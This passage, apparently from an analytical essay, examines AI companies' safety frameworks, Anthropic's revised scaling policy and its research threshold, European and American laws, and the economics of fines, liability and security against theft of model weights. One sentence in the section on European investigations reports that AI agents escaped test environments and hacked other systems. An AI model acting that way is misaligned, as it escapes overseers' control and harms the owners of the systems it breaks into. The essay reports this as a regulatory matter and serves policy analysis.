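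Williams and Freund report a second justification. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They also stress that Anthropic weakened only its promises about future safeguards, not any safeguard already in place. The old promises had an escape clause that applied if rivals did less.

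But keeping the same safeguards on a more dangerous model increases the risk. If the chance that a stolen model leads to catastrophe rises from 1% to 3%, the expected harm from a 7.1% chance of theft triples.

Critics make several other objections, which Williams and Freund set out:

- **Weaker signals.** A real pause would have shown governments that Anthropic thought the danger serious. A report that admits to unacceptable risk while the company carries on will not have the same effect.
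- **Lost trust.** Anthropic let people believe that the pause commitment was binding, so they have less reason to believe its new promises.
- **Imitation.** Companies that copied the original policy may now copy the retreat without adopting the new reports.
- **Self-assessment.** Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its progress and chooses what to redact.

Williams and Freund were hostile at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They may be right, but honesty does not make the remaining risk more acceptable to the people who bear it.

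Anthropic retained some conditional promises to delay. It will delay a "highly capable" model as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which was Anthropic's original worry.

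### When the threshold came

Anthropic soon had to apply the new policy. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the research threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic says this threshold has been hard to apply.

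METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that there was still room for disagreement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to extensive private data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

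On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company had published an assessment the day before saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model, while the statement to investors concerns the company's rate of progress.

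Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI development. A model that reached it would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by states. Under version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt comparable security, and commits itself to research and monitoring. Anthropic therefore dropped its ASL-4 requirement less than nine months before it might have applied.

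Anthropic did slow down later that month, although neither a fine nor its policy required it to. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no security incident had prompted the delay, which he called very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up.

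The delay let Anthropic move staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). We cannot tell from this number how many problems remain or whether a state's hackers could still get in.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach the level he fears, in which case the waits would add only 84 days. Anthropic describes the waiting period as an experiment that it may extend, but it could also end the experiment.

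Anthropic disclosed in one of its new reports in August that its bioweapon filters had been off for about 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders could not have found this gap by reading the policy, so the disclosure counts in favour of the reports. But it also means that for most of a year the company's protection was below the level it had published.

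### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the ratings

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set their own levels, and both take rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

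As of 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale directly, recommending security around SL2 for models that reached its first weapons-related thresholds and around SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Google DeepMind presented these as recommendations for the whole field, because one company's security does much less good if a thief can steal a similar model from another. All three companies therefore treat the strongest security as partly dependent on competitors.

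In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from every framework would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or to name a capability at which they would pause development.

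The ratings assess written documents, so a company with good security and a vague framework would score badly. The criteria also reward numerical limits, which developers can't yet check reliably. But the lack of pause thresholds is harder to excuse, because a company can name a capability at which it would stop without calculating a probability. Two months after the review, Anthropic removed its pause commitment.

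### Laws that leave the number blank

Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate these frameworks. The table covers only the largest developers.

| Law | Acceptable risk | Security | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The company defines its criteria, justifies them and proceeds only if the risk meets them | Adequate protection for the model, against attackers that the company names, including insiders | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
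| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The company publishes a framework with its own thresholds and must follow it | The framework describes how the company protects unreleased weights | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of these laws sets a maximum probability of catastrophe or requires a particular RAND level. The Code of Practice comes closest to the duty in British safety law, because the company must defend its judgement to a regulator that can reject it. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way.

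California's law mainly requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes. A developer that breaks its framework could be fined, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the broader ambitions in that policy do not automatically become legal duties.

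The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor agreed to sign only after negotiating changes, and the final law instead follows California's approach of publication and reporting.

The first serious test may come in Europe. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account (December 2026) of a Bloomberg report. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission will have trouble policing the period before release, when a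 company may already hold dangerous model weights that a thief could steal.

### Washington's hold over releases

The US government has no law that sets an acceptable level of risk for AI, but it has shown that it can stop a release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the events. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement under which officials could see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

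Lawfare's analysis calls this a licensing system in practice. It differs from the nuclear bands in that ONR publishes its limits and invites comments on them. Developers cannot build to a standard they do not know, and the public cannot judge whether that standard protects them or serves some other aim.

In September the White House chose a softer approach, a one-page accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for four tiers of checks, including outside evaluation and supervision by an independent board. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. An outside evaluator could catch a company that breaks its own rules, but the accord leaves the companies to police themselves.

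### Fines beside the stakes

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine of 3% is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or ten and a half minutes' revenue. SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in damage, which is 1,000 times the maximum penalty for a violation.

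The next table uses the same imaginary developer, on the generous assumption that every theft leads to the maximum fine. It also shows what happens if, after a catastrophe, courts can take everything owned by a company worth $1 trillion.

| What the developer has to count | Expected loss per theft | Security spending | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own loss | $10 billion | $607 million | 7.1% |
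| Plus a $1 million fine | $10.001 billion | $35,000 more | 7.1% |
| Plus a $1.5 billion fine instead | $11.5 billion | $658 million | 6.6% |
| Its own loss and full liability, up to its assets | About $20 billion | $900 million | 5.0% |
| Everyone's losses | $110 billion | $2.25 billion | 2.1% |

The European fine closes only about 3% of the gap between what the developer spends and what it should spend. California's fine barely changes the budget, although the law may still help by forcing companies to publish frameworks and report incidents. The exact figures depend on the invented losses, but the ranking would change only if outsiders would lose much less.

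As with the online shop, a fine for a missing safeguard only has to exceed what the company saves by leaving it out. But when AI companies are racing each other, the largest saving may be time. Suppose reaching SL4 would delay a model by six weeks, and the company would lose $2.5 billion of business to rivals. It would rather pay a $1.5 billion fine than wait, and if it thought a regulator would catch it only half the time, the expected fine would fall to $750 million.

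The same fine might be enough if the company's rivals were waiting too. If the company could gain only $1 billion by going ahead before them, a $1.5 billion fine that it was certain to pay would deter it. A fine of this size could therefore maintain a shared delay, but it could not stop a race already under way.

### Liability for a loss no company could pay

Liability has more effect than fines in the table because the company could lose everything. But it still leaves the developer far short of the best budget, because the catastrophe costs $10 trillion and the company owns only $1 trillion. This is Shavell's problem of the firm too poor to pay for the harm it causes, and here the harm is too large for any insurer to cover.

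Victims might also struggle to prove their case. They would have to show that the attackers used that company's stolen model, that the company had been careless, and that the attack would have failed without the model. The attackers would have no reason to keep records, and after the worst disasters a court might no longer be able to hear the claim.

Law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around the first difficulty in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company took. The imaginary developer would pay $100 billion after any theft that caused some provable harm, instead of $10 trillion after one theft in 100. It could afford that, and if every theft led to such a case, it would choose the best budget,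 $2.25 billion.

The proposal replaces the problem of paying damages with the problem of estimating risk. The court would have to decide that one theft in 100 leads to catastrophe. If it decided on one in 1,000, the damages would be $10 billion and the developer would spend only $900 million, the same as under ordinary liability. Judges would have to make that estimate from the same poor evidence that has stopped developers from setting risk thresholds. Even so, damages based on a rough estimate could close more of the gap than a rule that applies only after a catastrophe.

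### Restrictions and shared standards

A government can stop a release without estimating damages or finding money to collect. The American restriction on Anthropic's models lasted 19 days. If models under such an order brought in half of a developer's $50 billion annual revenue, 19 days without them would cost $1.3 billion, nearly as much as the maximum European fine. The loss would also grow each day until the company fixed the problem, so delaying the fix would no longer be profitable. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

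But a ban on release is poorly suited to preventing theft, because the weights exist as soon as training ends and the company may use the model internally for months before releasing it. To reduce the risk of theft during that time, a regulator would have to set conditions on training or internal use, which means inspecting the company's security before the model is for sale. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy similarly tied the pause to training.

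A shared standard addresses the race more directly. Suppose three developers have similar models, and the yearly chance of theft is 2% at two of them and 20% at the third. The chance that at least one model is stolen is about 23%. Halving the risk at both of the safer companies lowers that chance only to about 22%, while halving it at the third lowers it to about 14%. This is Varian's weakest-link case, and it supports Google DeepMind's point that security matters less when only some companies adopt it. The third company should still reduce its own risk, even if it has to act alone.

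Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that companies can also raise each other's standards without a law. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 fits his account. But a company can easily publish a framework of its own, while SL4 security slows down the researchers who work under it, so this kind of pressure is likely to be weakest for the most burdensome protections.

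Amodei accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies the other way. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies, limit how fast AI improves itself, and control the pace of frontier development. Federal rules would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. The proposal suits him partly because it would bind his rivals as well as Anthropic, but that is no reason to reject it. Inspectors who can check every company's security would also give Anthropic the evidence required by its conditional promise. Anthropic would then have to delay its own models until they were at least as safe as its competitors'.

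American rules would not bind developers in other countries, some of whom publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Because nobody needs to steal a public model, better security at one company protects people only from abilities that its models have and public ones lack. Public models may catch up within months, but until then a stolen model could give a thief abilities that defenders have not yet prepared for. Security near SL4 would therefore still give defenders time to prepare.
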